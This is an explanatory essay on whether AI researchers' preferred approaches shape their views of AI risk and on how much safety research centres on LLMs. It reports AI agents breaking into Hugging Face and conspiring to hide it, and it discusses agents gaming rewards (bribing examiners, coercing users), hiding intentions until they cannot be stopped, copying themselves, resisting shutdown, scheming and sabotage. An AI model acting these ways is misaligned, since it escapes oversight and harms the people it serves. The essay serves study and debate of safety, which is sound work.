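LLMs continued to produce new mathematical results in 2026. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or advanced 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In early December Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional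 spaces, with a five-page counterexample.

These results make it hard to believe that a system trained on human text can only rearrange what people already know. They also refute the claim that errors must ruin any long answer, since computers have checked several of the proofs line by line.

The results on Chollet's own tests are even less favorable to the alternatives. He designed the ARC puzzles to measure how well a system picks up a new skill from very few examples, which he thought LLMs did badly. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, and became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Astra got the perfect score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and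 scored 70.3 percent with the standard one. The best models had scored under 1 percent when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March.

Silver and Sutton can reasonably claim part of the credit. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can often check the result. The successes are strong evidence for combining reinforcement learning with pretraining, but they do not show how much each stage contributed. They also come from areas where rewards are clear, as in go.

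These achievements do less to weaken LeCun's argument about the physical world, because none of them involves handling an object. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in the ABC News story that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, which requires predicting geometry, movement and contact. A mathematical proof provides very little evidence for or against that ability.

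LLM-based systems were also less impressive at inventing better ways to build AI. Epoch AI, a research group, let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. For now, people still have to come up with most of the alternatives to LLMs, and they need funding to do it.

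## Does a researcher's favoured approach shape which risks they see?

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio kept neural network research going and shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work, but they now disagree about whether AI could end human life. If loyalty to an approach blinded researchers to its dangers, Hinton and Bengio should be as unworried as LeCun, but both are worried.

### Three founders of deep learning

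In September 2026 Hinton told the Atlantic that an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that it should get rid of people. He thought a really intelligent one would realise that its users wanted a better world to live in. According to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he did not find this very reassuring, because today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal someone gives them. They may also work out subgoals of their own, such as surviving or taking control, because these help them achieve it.

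Bengio is also worried. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he compared training an AI to raising a baby tiger without knowing whether the adult will be friendly. He told Fortune that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

In an interview published on October 1, 2026, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The article's headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), combines two of his answers. In the article, his "zero concerns" are about recent incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. In one of these, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain tests of such agents.

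Hinton drew the opposite lesson from the same attack. He pointed out that the agents had been told to exploit a software flaw, then worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they did. He and LeCun disagree about whether better engineering will still contain such agents once they are much more capable. They hardly disagree about the agents' motives, since LeCun also thought they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

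Hinton has worked on neural networks for longer than either of the others, and he fears them partly because they work so well. So a researcher can be committed to an approach for a long time and still worry about it. But all three could be judging the danger by what they expect deep learning to lead to next.

### Do doubts about LLMs explain the difference?

LeCun's doubts about LLMs give him an obvious reason to be calmer than the other two, since anyone who shares them should also doubt that a bigger LLM will take over the world. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he repeated these doubts in an April lecture. He makes the same argument about risk in a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park [박], 2026), saying that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and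 software, it mostly reproduces what people already know.

LeCun's doubts about LLMs explain his view of current systems but not of later ones. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks this could happen in five to ten years with a different design. On that timetable, the limits he sees in LLMs would only delay any risks from human-level AI.

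His calm about later systems has to come from other beliefs. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that no machine suddenly becomes powerful enough to rule people. He expects people to direct machines that solve problems better than they do, much as a professor directs a gifted doctoral student. "We will still be their boss," he told Manyika. He also thinks other designs will be easier to control than LLMs. The description of Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (2026), a podcast interview, lists among his views that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe". He can hold that view and stay calm only because he thinks LLMs are too limited to cause a catastrophe.

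Other people who doubt LLMs disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, agrees with Silver and Sutton that LLMs will not be central to the most powerful future systems, but he is far more alarmed than they are. Both views appear in his long reply to an essay of theirs, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025).

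| Researcher | Expected successor to LLMs | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World models with built-in guardrails | Not worried about extinction |
| Sutton | Reinforcement learning from experience | Asks why people already fear AIs that "don't even exist yet" |
| Silver | Reinforcement learning from experience | Calls the risk of extinction a global priority, and has sketched a remedy |
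| Byrnes | Brain-like reinforcement learning | Expects such systems to be indifferent to human life unless someone invents a new technique |

All four reject LLMs as the main route to powerful AI, so their doubts about LLMs can't account for the differences between them.

The dangers LeCun sees in AI match his views on openness better than his views on LLMs. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said in 2026 that AI assistants would control what everyone reads and hears, and that democracy would be in trouble without a wide choice of them. He had argued hard inside Meta for releasing Llama 2 openly. Wanting open release could give someone reason to emphasise the danger of a few companies controlling AI, but beliefs about risk can also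 shape views on openness, since people who fear dangerous AI have reason to oppose open release. It isn't clear from LeCun's statements which belief came first.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is another researcher whose approach and view of risk go together. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he explains that he studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon and regards "superintelligence" as a science-fiction term. Thinking about markets may have made him sceptical of a single all-powerful machine, or he may have chosen to study markets because he was already sceptical.

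LeCun explains his opponents' fears in a similar way. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes extinction risk seriously. Anyone's views can easily be explained this way. LeCun has a company to promote and Byrnes has a research subject to defend, but these interests don't show that either of them is wrong.

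### What surveys add

Surveys cover more people, but the best-known ones were not designed to compare supporters of different approaches. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people might be unable to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will adopt the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. This idea is the core of Hinton's argument.

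The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they may never have looked into them because they were not worried. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain LeCun's view well, since he has been debating the subject publicly for years.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on 22 people who tried to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but one of the best was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm to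 humanity over that period at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent.

Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. A researcher's favoured approach could easily affect their view of timing, because people who think the main approach is a dead end should expect powerful AI later. But the concerned group were all specialists and most of the sceptics were general forecasters, so profession may explain the gap just as well as beliefs about technology do.

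### LeCun's guardrails

Founders' claims about the safety of their own designs are a more direct test, because others can check the reasoning. LeCun's (2024) lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, present his design as a path to systems that are "steerable and safe". Its guardrails are penalties in the function that the system minimises when it plans.

Suppose a robot is fetching coffee. The short route has a task cost of 2, but the robot would knock someone over, which adds a guardrail cost of 1,000. The long route has a task cost of 5 and breaks no guardrail, so the robot takes it. The guardrails apply every time the system makes a plan, whereas an LLM has only learned a tendency to avoid harmful outputs. Engineers could also read and test the guardrails separately, which is an advantage over searching for a tendency in billions of weights.

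When Hinton suggested that AI should have "maternal instincts" towards people, as Fortune (2025) reported, LeCun called it a simplified version of his own idea. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*, LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, along with many simple ones such as not running people over. The two men want roughly the same remedy, but LeCun is much more confident that engineers can build it.

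In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that LeCun's design might lead to a kind and controllable AI, but only if somebody first solves a hard problem that Byrnes doubts anyone knows how to solve. The problem lies in the Intrinsic Cost module, which works loosely like innate human drives, such as the drive to avoid pain. LeCun plans to set this module in advance, while a second part, the critic, learns to predict the module's future costs.

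A designer can connect a drive like pain to a damage sensor, but empathy has no equivalent sensor, so someone has to specify in code which events in the machine's world model count as harming or disobeying a person. If the robot's cameras miss a child behind a door, the predicted guardrail cost is zero and the robot takes the short route. A cleverer machine could also harm people in ways the guardrail's designer never thought of.

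*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) replies to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's design that might fix these problems. It also recommends studying the design even if nobody builds it, as practice for finding flaws in safety proposals that AI systems write. The need for these changes supports part of Byrnes's point, because LeCun had presented safety as built into the architecture.

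Readers who discussed Byrnes's post offered LeCun a better defence. They read him as wanting layers of safeguards that let people recover when a machine behaves badly, rather than a machine with perfect values. Self-driving cars work this way, and engineers can test their parts one at a time. LeCun himself often compares AI safety to that of aircraft, which became safe through decades of crashes, investigations and repairs. The comparison works as long as people can always investigate and repair the machine, and Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton is mostly about why they might not be able to.

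### Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards

Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn from measurements of the world, such as profit, exam results or energy use, instead of from human judgements of each action. They recognise that an agent pursuing one fixed measurement might not do what its user wants, so they propose letting a neural network choose and combine measurements to suit the user. If someone asks for help getting fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination then changes over time in response to how satisfied the user reports being.

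Byrnes, who finds the description vague, reads it as something like

*r* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*s*₁₀₀

where each *s* is a measurement and each *w* is the importance the system gives it. The agent learns to maximise the reward *r*, while a separate, smaller learning system changes the *w*s to please the user. Silver thinks this could solve the famous problem of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked for paperclips. On his account, people would become distressed as the paperclips piled up, the system would detect this, and it would start pursuing a different combination of measurements. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

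Byrnes starts with what the agent could do to earn its reward. An agent rewarded for the user's step count can attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise all day. If the reward depends on an exam result, the agent can bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because an agent with enough power can force the user to report being satisfied.

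A second difficulty would remain even if the reward were perfect. An agent of this kind usually judges a plan by *V*(*s*), its learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Normally the agent corrects the estimate after acting and seeing the result, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward. Byrnes gives the example of the many people who avoid an addictive drug they would find highly rewarding, because their learned judgement overrules the reward. This is sensible for a person, but if an AI agent's judgement overruled its reward in the same way, a programmer relying on the reward to control the agent would lose control of it.

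Byrnes offers an explanation for how Silver and Sutton have built very successful agents without solving either problem. When an agent misbehaves, its programmers switch it off, change the reward or the training, and try again. He expects this to keep working for some time, but says it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee that the programmers may switch it off. Such an agent has reason to behave well until it can no longer be stopped. If he is right, decades of success with games provide almost no evidence about agents that can plan this well, which are the ones that matter most.

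Byrnes thinks LLMs have given people the wrong impression that an agent will become kind by spending time with kind people. An LLM picks up human habits directly, because it learns to produce the words in its training text in the same contexts. A reinforcement learning agent that sees someone queuing for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but doesn't thereby acquire a wish to respect queues. Most humans do have that wish, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to reproduce.

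Finally, he argues that if every setting of the 100 *w*s in the adjustable combination produces a dangerous agent, a clever way of choosing between the settings won't help. He calls the range of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

Byrnes considers rewarding an agent only for short-term results. This would reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind studied one such method, called MONA. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although he has not found one after years of full-time work.

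The most interesting objection in the comments is that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway, because a system that cheats at its tasks is not much use. On this argument, nobody could build an extremely capable system without first developing tools against cheating. Byrnes replied that ordinary trial and error would probably correct the dishonesty of early-2025 LLMs, but he thought it would not work on agents able to anticipate the corrections. Another commenter agreed with him that developers might patch every case they test and still fail in extreme ones.

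The argument depends most on his claim about trial and error. If agents become deceptive gradually and incompetently, people will have many chances to notice. Byrnes allows for such warning signs, but he expects developers to train them away and congratulate themselves. The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. The agents tried to hide what they were doing well before anyone would call them superhuman, and people found out. Ma reports that OpenAI then disclosed more break-ins, some of which happened after it had added extra safeguards.

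Byrnes believes that Silver and Sutton overlooked problems known since at least 2011 because they weren't really trying, and he contrasts this with the effort Silver put into his Go programs. Loyalty to reinforcement learning might explain such a lapse, but so might selection. Researchers who think an approach will probably kill people are unlikely to spend a career on it, so those who remain would look complacent even if their work had never changed their opinions. Byrnes himself is evidence against a simple link between working on an approach and being complacent about its risks, since he expects powerful AI to use reinforcement learning, has studied it closely for years, and is frightened of it.

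### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's worry about risk changed his approach. After helping to establish deep learning, he became one of its most alarmed critics, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop a safer kind of system. He calls the system Scientist AI and describes it as "non-agentic", meaning it has no goals of its own to pursue in the world. It is supposed to explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true.

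Its first use would be as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block it if

*P*(harm | action, situation) > τ

where τ is a limit that people choose. With τ at one in 10,000, for example, it would stop an action with an estimated one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The attraction is that a system with no goals has nothing to gain from lying about the answer. The estimates still have to be accurate for actions that nobody has tried before, which is where Byrnes expects learned judgements to fail. A company also has to be willing to install the guardrail.

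Bengio told podcast host Robert Wiblin that a later version could itself act as an agent. LawZero would then need to show that an honest predictor stays harmless when somebody uses its predictions to choose actions. The change of approach is also smaller than the name suggests. Bengio says the main differences are what the system is trained to do and the format of its data, and that he isn't rebuilding AI from scratch. LawZero has raised about $35 million from donors, but a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions.

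The order of events makes this good evidence that fear can change what a founder works on. Later events suggest that a founder's work can also change how worried he is. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year because his own research pointed to a technical solution. Like LeCun and Silver, he now had his own design, and he also thought it would make AI much safer.

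Bengio's optimism may be justified, since a good idea for preventing a disaster should make people less worried about it. But he would seem just as optimistic if he were too fond of his own idea, and approval from researchers with no connection to LawZero would help to show which explanation is right. He still worries about AI in general, and told Wiblin that deliberate misuse and the concentration of power may now be even more likely than an accidental loss of control. Scientist AI would do little to prevent the concentration of power.

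### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the goal-maximising agent

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two founders of safety research, described the danger as a very capable agent pursuing a badly specified goal. The standard illustration is the paperclip machine, and Hinton's story about carbon dioxide has the same structure. Their picture of a future AI influenced their followers much as a favoured method would, by suggesting which problems were worth solving, although neither was defending a method of building AI.

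Alex Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, was one of those followers. His theorems about when agents seek power showed, roughly, that the best strategy for most goals keeps many options open, which usually includes not being switched off. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) now regards this as thousands of hours of misdirected work, and he estimates that the field lost tens of thousands of hours to such early errors.

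His main example is a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which dismissed reinforcement learning as unpromising because it creates systems that seek to maximise a reward signal. Turner thinks this misunderstands what a reward does. In a simplified form of a common training method, the change in a network's weights θ after an action is

Δθ = α *A* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network chooses action *a* in situation *s*, *A* is how much better the action turned out than expected, and α sets the size of the step. Training makes the action more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. So the reward controls how strongly training reinforces an action. Nothing in the formula makes the network want rewards, or even know that they exist. Turner adds that reinforcement learning from human ratings became the best available tool for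 making LLMs behave, the opposite of what Bostrom had predicted.

However, the formula does not rule out a network that comes to want rewards. If wanting them led to actions that scored well, training would strengthen the wanting too. Turner concedes that humans are the best argument against his view, because human brains use a form of reinforcement learning and people often care about something close to the reward.

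Turner also attacks an argument that training is likely to produce a "schemer", an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. According to this argument, there are more possible schemers than honest systems, because a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals. Turner quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to a network learning to add two four-digit numbers. Almost all the possible solutions that fit its training examples get most other sums wrong. By that reasoning, the network should only memorise its examples, yet real networks learn to add. Training favours some solutions over others, so the number of possible solutions of each kind is a poor guide to which one it will find.

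This refutes the counting argument, but Turner does not claim that alignment is easy, and he was discussing LLMs with only a little reinforcement learning. A commenter asked about systems trained for a very long time on the results of their actions, until they learned to pursue outcomes in all kinds of circumstances. Turner agreed that training such systems "could be a very bad idea", though he did not think disaster would follow by default.

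Developers have since moved a long way in that direction. Turner also wrote in 2024 that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally sought to maximise its reward. That claim is harder to defend after the Hugging Face attack. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). That motive is much closer to Bostrom's picture than to a system with no interest in rewards, though wanting to know how a test is scored isn't quite the same as wanting a high score above everything else.

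Byrnes defends the older framing, although he wasn't answering Turner. He wrote that safety researchers had already understood nearly all of his case against Silver and Sutton fifteen years before he made it. He thinks the old arguments fit an agent that learns mainly from rewards and makes long-term plans, and that people went wrong only by applying them to LLMs that mostly imitate human text. Turner's critique and Byrnes's defence are largely compatible because they are about different kinds of AI.

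Turner's account is strong evidence that the founders of safety research influenced what he worked on, because he is describing his own career and has no reason to exaggerate his mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the whole field, and his figure of tens of thousands of hours is a guess. His theorems about power-seeking might become useful again if agents like Silver's succeed.

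## How much safety research assumes LLMs?

Turner's criticisms of the old safety arguments were about LLMs, and most safety researchers now have LLMs in mind too. Estimates of how many do range from about half, based on a count of papers, to over 95 percent, based on one researcher's guess about what his colleagues expect.

### A count from before LLMs took over

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that safety researchers often analyse a problem within one approach to AI. Their example is interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system partway through a task), which researchers have studied in reinforcement learning. An agent that learns from rewards may learn to resist being switched off. A solution designed for that agent may be irrelevant to a program that only sorts photographs, which has no incentive to resist.

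To find out which approaches safety research covered, they divided AI paradigms into artefacts, which are the kinds of system people build (such as robots or chatbots), and techniques, which are the methods for building them (such as reinforcement learning). The two can vary separately. A company could build a medical chatbot from handwritten rules or from a neural network. Bad advice from either would hurt a patient equally, but only the neural network has weights for an interpretability researcher to examine.

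Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then searched AI Topics, a collection of research and media documents from the main American association of AI researchers, to see how safety work was spread across artefacts and techniques. They found the work "heavily weighted towards certain research paradigms" and not good enough at anticipating more capable systems. They wanted researchers to state which artefacts and techniques each safety problem applies to, so that gaps would be easier to see.

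A count of documents measures attention rather than effort, and one collection may not represent the whole field. But the result is useful because it dates from 2020, when LLMs were still a small part of AI research, so they can't be the original reason safety work was lopsided.

### Sixty research agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year to November 30, 2025 in much more detail. It sorts about 700 papers and posts into roughly 70 "agendas", each a body of work with similar methods, aims or people. Sixty of these agendas fall into four groups. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* lists 222 papers on changing or supervising what a model does, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 202 on what happens inside it, the evaluations group lists another 183, and *Theory* lists 65.

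The table groups the 60 agendas by what their short descriptions require. This is a rough test, because some agendas could reasonably go in a different row.

| What the research needs | Agendas | Papers listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that uses language | 17 | 162 | Monitoring a model's written reasoning; shaping its character |
| Existing models to test | 12 | 183 | Tests for dangerous abilities; attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
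| A neural network of almost any kind | 19 | 226 | Most interpretability; removing dangerous knowledge |
| No LLM and no particular kind of network | 12 | 101 | Safe reinforcement learning; mathematical theories of agents |

The top two rows contain 51 percent of the 672 listed papers. These papers depend almost completely on LLMs, since the leading models that people test are LLMs. Only 15 percent are in the bottom row. The remaining papers could in principle be about any neural network, but in practice most of them also study LLMs.

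Sparse coding, the largest interpretability agenda with 44 papers, is a good example. It starts from *x*, the list of numbers that describes a network's activity at one moment. A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers rewrite the list as

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity that ideally stands for one concept, and each *f* is how strongly that concept is present. Almost all the *f*s are zero at any moment, so a person has only a few active concepts to look at. The formula doesn't require language, but only six of the 44 titles on Arb Research's list mention images or video, and most of those six concern models that also process text. Reverse engineering, the next largest interpretability agenda, is slightly more varied. Three of its 33 papers are about systems trained by reinforcement learning or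 self-play, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program.

Control is the hardest agenda to classify. It consists of procedures for getting useful work out of an AI that may be trying to sabotage that work. That description fits almost any capable AI, but the experiments mostly use LLM agents. Without control's 22 papers, the bottom row's share would fall to 12 percent.

The paper counts probably understate how many people work on LLMs. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full time on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's training until its output is acceptable. Arb lists only 18 papers on it under pretraining and later training, presumably because much of the work goes into products instead of papers. Safe reinforcement learning has 11 papers but an estimated 20 to 70 people.

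The counts have other weaknesses. The same paper can appear under several agendas, and Arb spent only about two hours on each entry. The 60 agendas also leave out some of the clearest alternatives to LLMs, which Arb describes separately: Bengio's Scientist AI, Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI, and "guaranteed-safe AI", in which a system has to show that its outputs satisfy a formal safety specification. None depends on an LLM in principle, though all three are small compared with iterative alignment.

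Founders' loyalty doesn't seem to explain why safety research concentrates on LLMs. *Methodology*, Arb's account of how it compiled the review, calls iterative alignment "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Some agendas that need no LLM depend much more on individuals. For example, Vanessa Kosoy is the first name listed under a mathematical theory of learning agents, and John Wentworth is the first under a theory of how minds form concepts. Safety research seems to resemble AI research generally in that a few committed people sustain the minority approaches.

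### Safety research under other names

Arb's search favoured people who describe their work as AI safety. Arb looked for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, work by about 120 known safety researchers, and posts on two online forums. The search would probably have missed an engineer who works on keeping drones from hitting people and calls this "robust control".

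Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched more widely in *AI Safety for Everyone*, using two large indexes of academic research. They looked for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666, and added 117 more by following references to and from 11 influential works. They removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, had no stated safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

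They then used a program that maps which terms appear together in titles and abstracts. It found four clusters, none of them centred on LLMs. One was about people and society, including trust and accountability. Another was about safe reinforcement learning, especially controlling an agent that must obey fixed limits in uncertain surroundings. The other two were about the accuracy of classifiers and defences against adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to fool a network.

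This is good evidence that safety research is broader than Arb's list. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search on November 1, 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and they left out most work that had not been peer reviewed. LLM safety researchers publish much of their work without peer review. The two reviews therefore differ partly because they cover different periods and different research communities.

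The broader literature also deals mostly with different dangers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code. Making a classifier robust to blurry photographs is useful, but it would help little against the reward-maximising agents that worry Byrnes. Work on safe reinforcement learning is more relevant, because it deals with agents that learn from the results of their actions.

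### How many researchers expect LLMs to lead to superintelligence?

The work people publish may not reflect what they believe about the future. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that "probably >95%" of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

This number is one person's impression of a group he strongly disagrees with, and an outsider may easily overestimate how much the majority agree with one another. His explanation is more informative. He says that many of these people, if asked directly, will agree that AI methods could change in important ways before superintelligence, but then answer every other question about the future as if no such change will happen. If he is right, a survey that asked only the direct question would make the field look better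 prepared than it is.

A researcher can also have good reasons to study LLMs without expecting them to become superintelligent. LLMs might cause serious harm anyway, or they might invent their own successor, in which case people would want them to be trustworthy while doing so. Byrnes doubts the second possibility and expects LLMs to help researchers find that successor only in the way other research tools have. The Epoch AI experiment, in which two models failed to match a recent human-designed training method, gives his view some support.

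He also has to explain why nobody has found this better approach already, given how much money it would earn. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he thinks it happens, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example. His main argument is the human brain, which he takes as proof that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered. The brain shows that a better method is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it.

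### Google DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan explicitly relies on the assumption that the present way of building leading AI systems will remain the main way of improving them for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues call this the "current paradigm continuation assumption" and examine two objections that would defeat it.

One objection is that progress will stall before AI becomes dangerous. They reply that more computation, more data and better algorithms produced most of the past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates until about 2030, and that this growth will continue to make AI more capable. Better algorithms alone cut the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Their forecast relies on a 2024 study of four possible limits on computation: electricity, chips, data and unavoidable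 delays within a training run. The study concluded that developers could carry out a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030. Fourfold growth a year would produce that increase in a little under seven years.

The other objection is that a different approach will take over. They point to LLMs' head start in money and skills, but their main reply is that they know of no alternative, even an immature one, that comes close to competing. They admit that this isn't decisive, because sciences have often changed direction and nobody can know about every project.

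The assumption is fairly easy to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give two examples of alternatives that would violate it: systems that hardly learn at all, and computer emulations of individual human brains. LeCun's JEPA and Silver's agents seem to fit the plan's broad definition, so the assumption could still hold even if one of them replaced LLMs.

Many of the plan's methods are narrower than that. One has two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge can spot mistakes that neither copy would have pointed out in its own answers. Another asks the system to explain its reasoning in a form that people can check. The section on interpretability refers to understanding the algorithms inside "a trained LLM". A robot controlled by a JEPA might produce no written answers or reasoning. The evidence that learning and search will continue therefore supports these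 methods less than it seems to.

Shah and colleagues openly discuss what would happen if either objection proved right. If progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the danger it was meant to prevent. If another approach took over, the danger would remain and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their plan.

Whether they would have time to do so depends on another of their assumptions, approximate continuity. They expect no sudden large jump in ability as long as computation and research effort increase gradually. Byrnes expects such a jump from a new approach. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that, once it does anything impressive, it will be perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. A team of 30 could do that much work in a year. He bases this on the human brain, which can learn almost any job even though its design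 has to fit in a fairly small genome. The history of AI so far supports DeepMind's assumption, since LLMs took enormous effort to improve, but that history is mostly about the current approach, and Byrnes is making a claim about a different one.

A plan can also become outdated without a change of approach. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues put off dealing with the risk of "goal drift", in which a system learns so much in use, after its safety training, that its aims change. They did so partly because AI was still poor at picking up new skills on the fly. They cited Chollet's ARC puzzles as a test of that ability and recommended watching for improvement. About a year and a half later, GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly solved the second version of those puzzles. This is the kind of improvement they said would make goal drift more plausible, though high puzzle scores don't prove that a system's goals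 can drift.

### Why LLMs attract most of the work

The simplest reason is that LLMs exist and people use them. A researcher can test an idea on a real model this week and see whether it fails. Agents built on LLMs have also already attacked Hugging Face, which is the sort of trouble safety researchers want to prevent. Shah and colleagues describe the alternative as an "evidence dilemma". People who prepare for a danger before there is good evidence about it may spend years on a remedy that proves impractical or unnecessary.

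A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog goes further, arguing that existing techniques can probably align early human-level AI, at least under ideal conditions, and that theory won't advance quickly enough to predict whether a particular attempt will work. The post acknowledges that relying on these techniques largely means giving up on confident, principled arguments that a system is safe. That trade is reasonable if LLMs are the route to powerful AI, but worse if they aren't, since principles are more likely than adjustments to one kind of model to apply to something new.

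Access is another reason safety researchers study LLMs. Several developers release the weights of their LLMs, so a student can examine a fairly capable one without working for the company that made it. Ineffable Intelligence and Safe Superintelligence have released nothing for outsiders to study. Meta has released V-JEPA 2, but few people rely on it, so making it safer would protect almost nobody at present.

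Companies have the strongest need for safety work on LLMs because they sell them. Customers will notice if a chatbot gives dangerous advice or ignores instructions, so iterative alignment improves the product as well as its safety. Arb Research says most of the industry pays for this work. DeepMind's plan also stays close to current methods because its developers think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they want protections they can quickly add to the systems they already train. They also recommend slower research that could provide greater safety, such as mathematical theories of agents, but not as their main plan.

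A company doesn't have to order its researchers to study LLMs. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers choose for themselves. But OpenAI hires people who want to work on its models and gives them the computers to do it, so their choices will still mostly concern LLMs.

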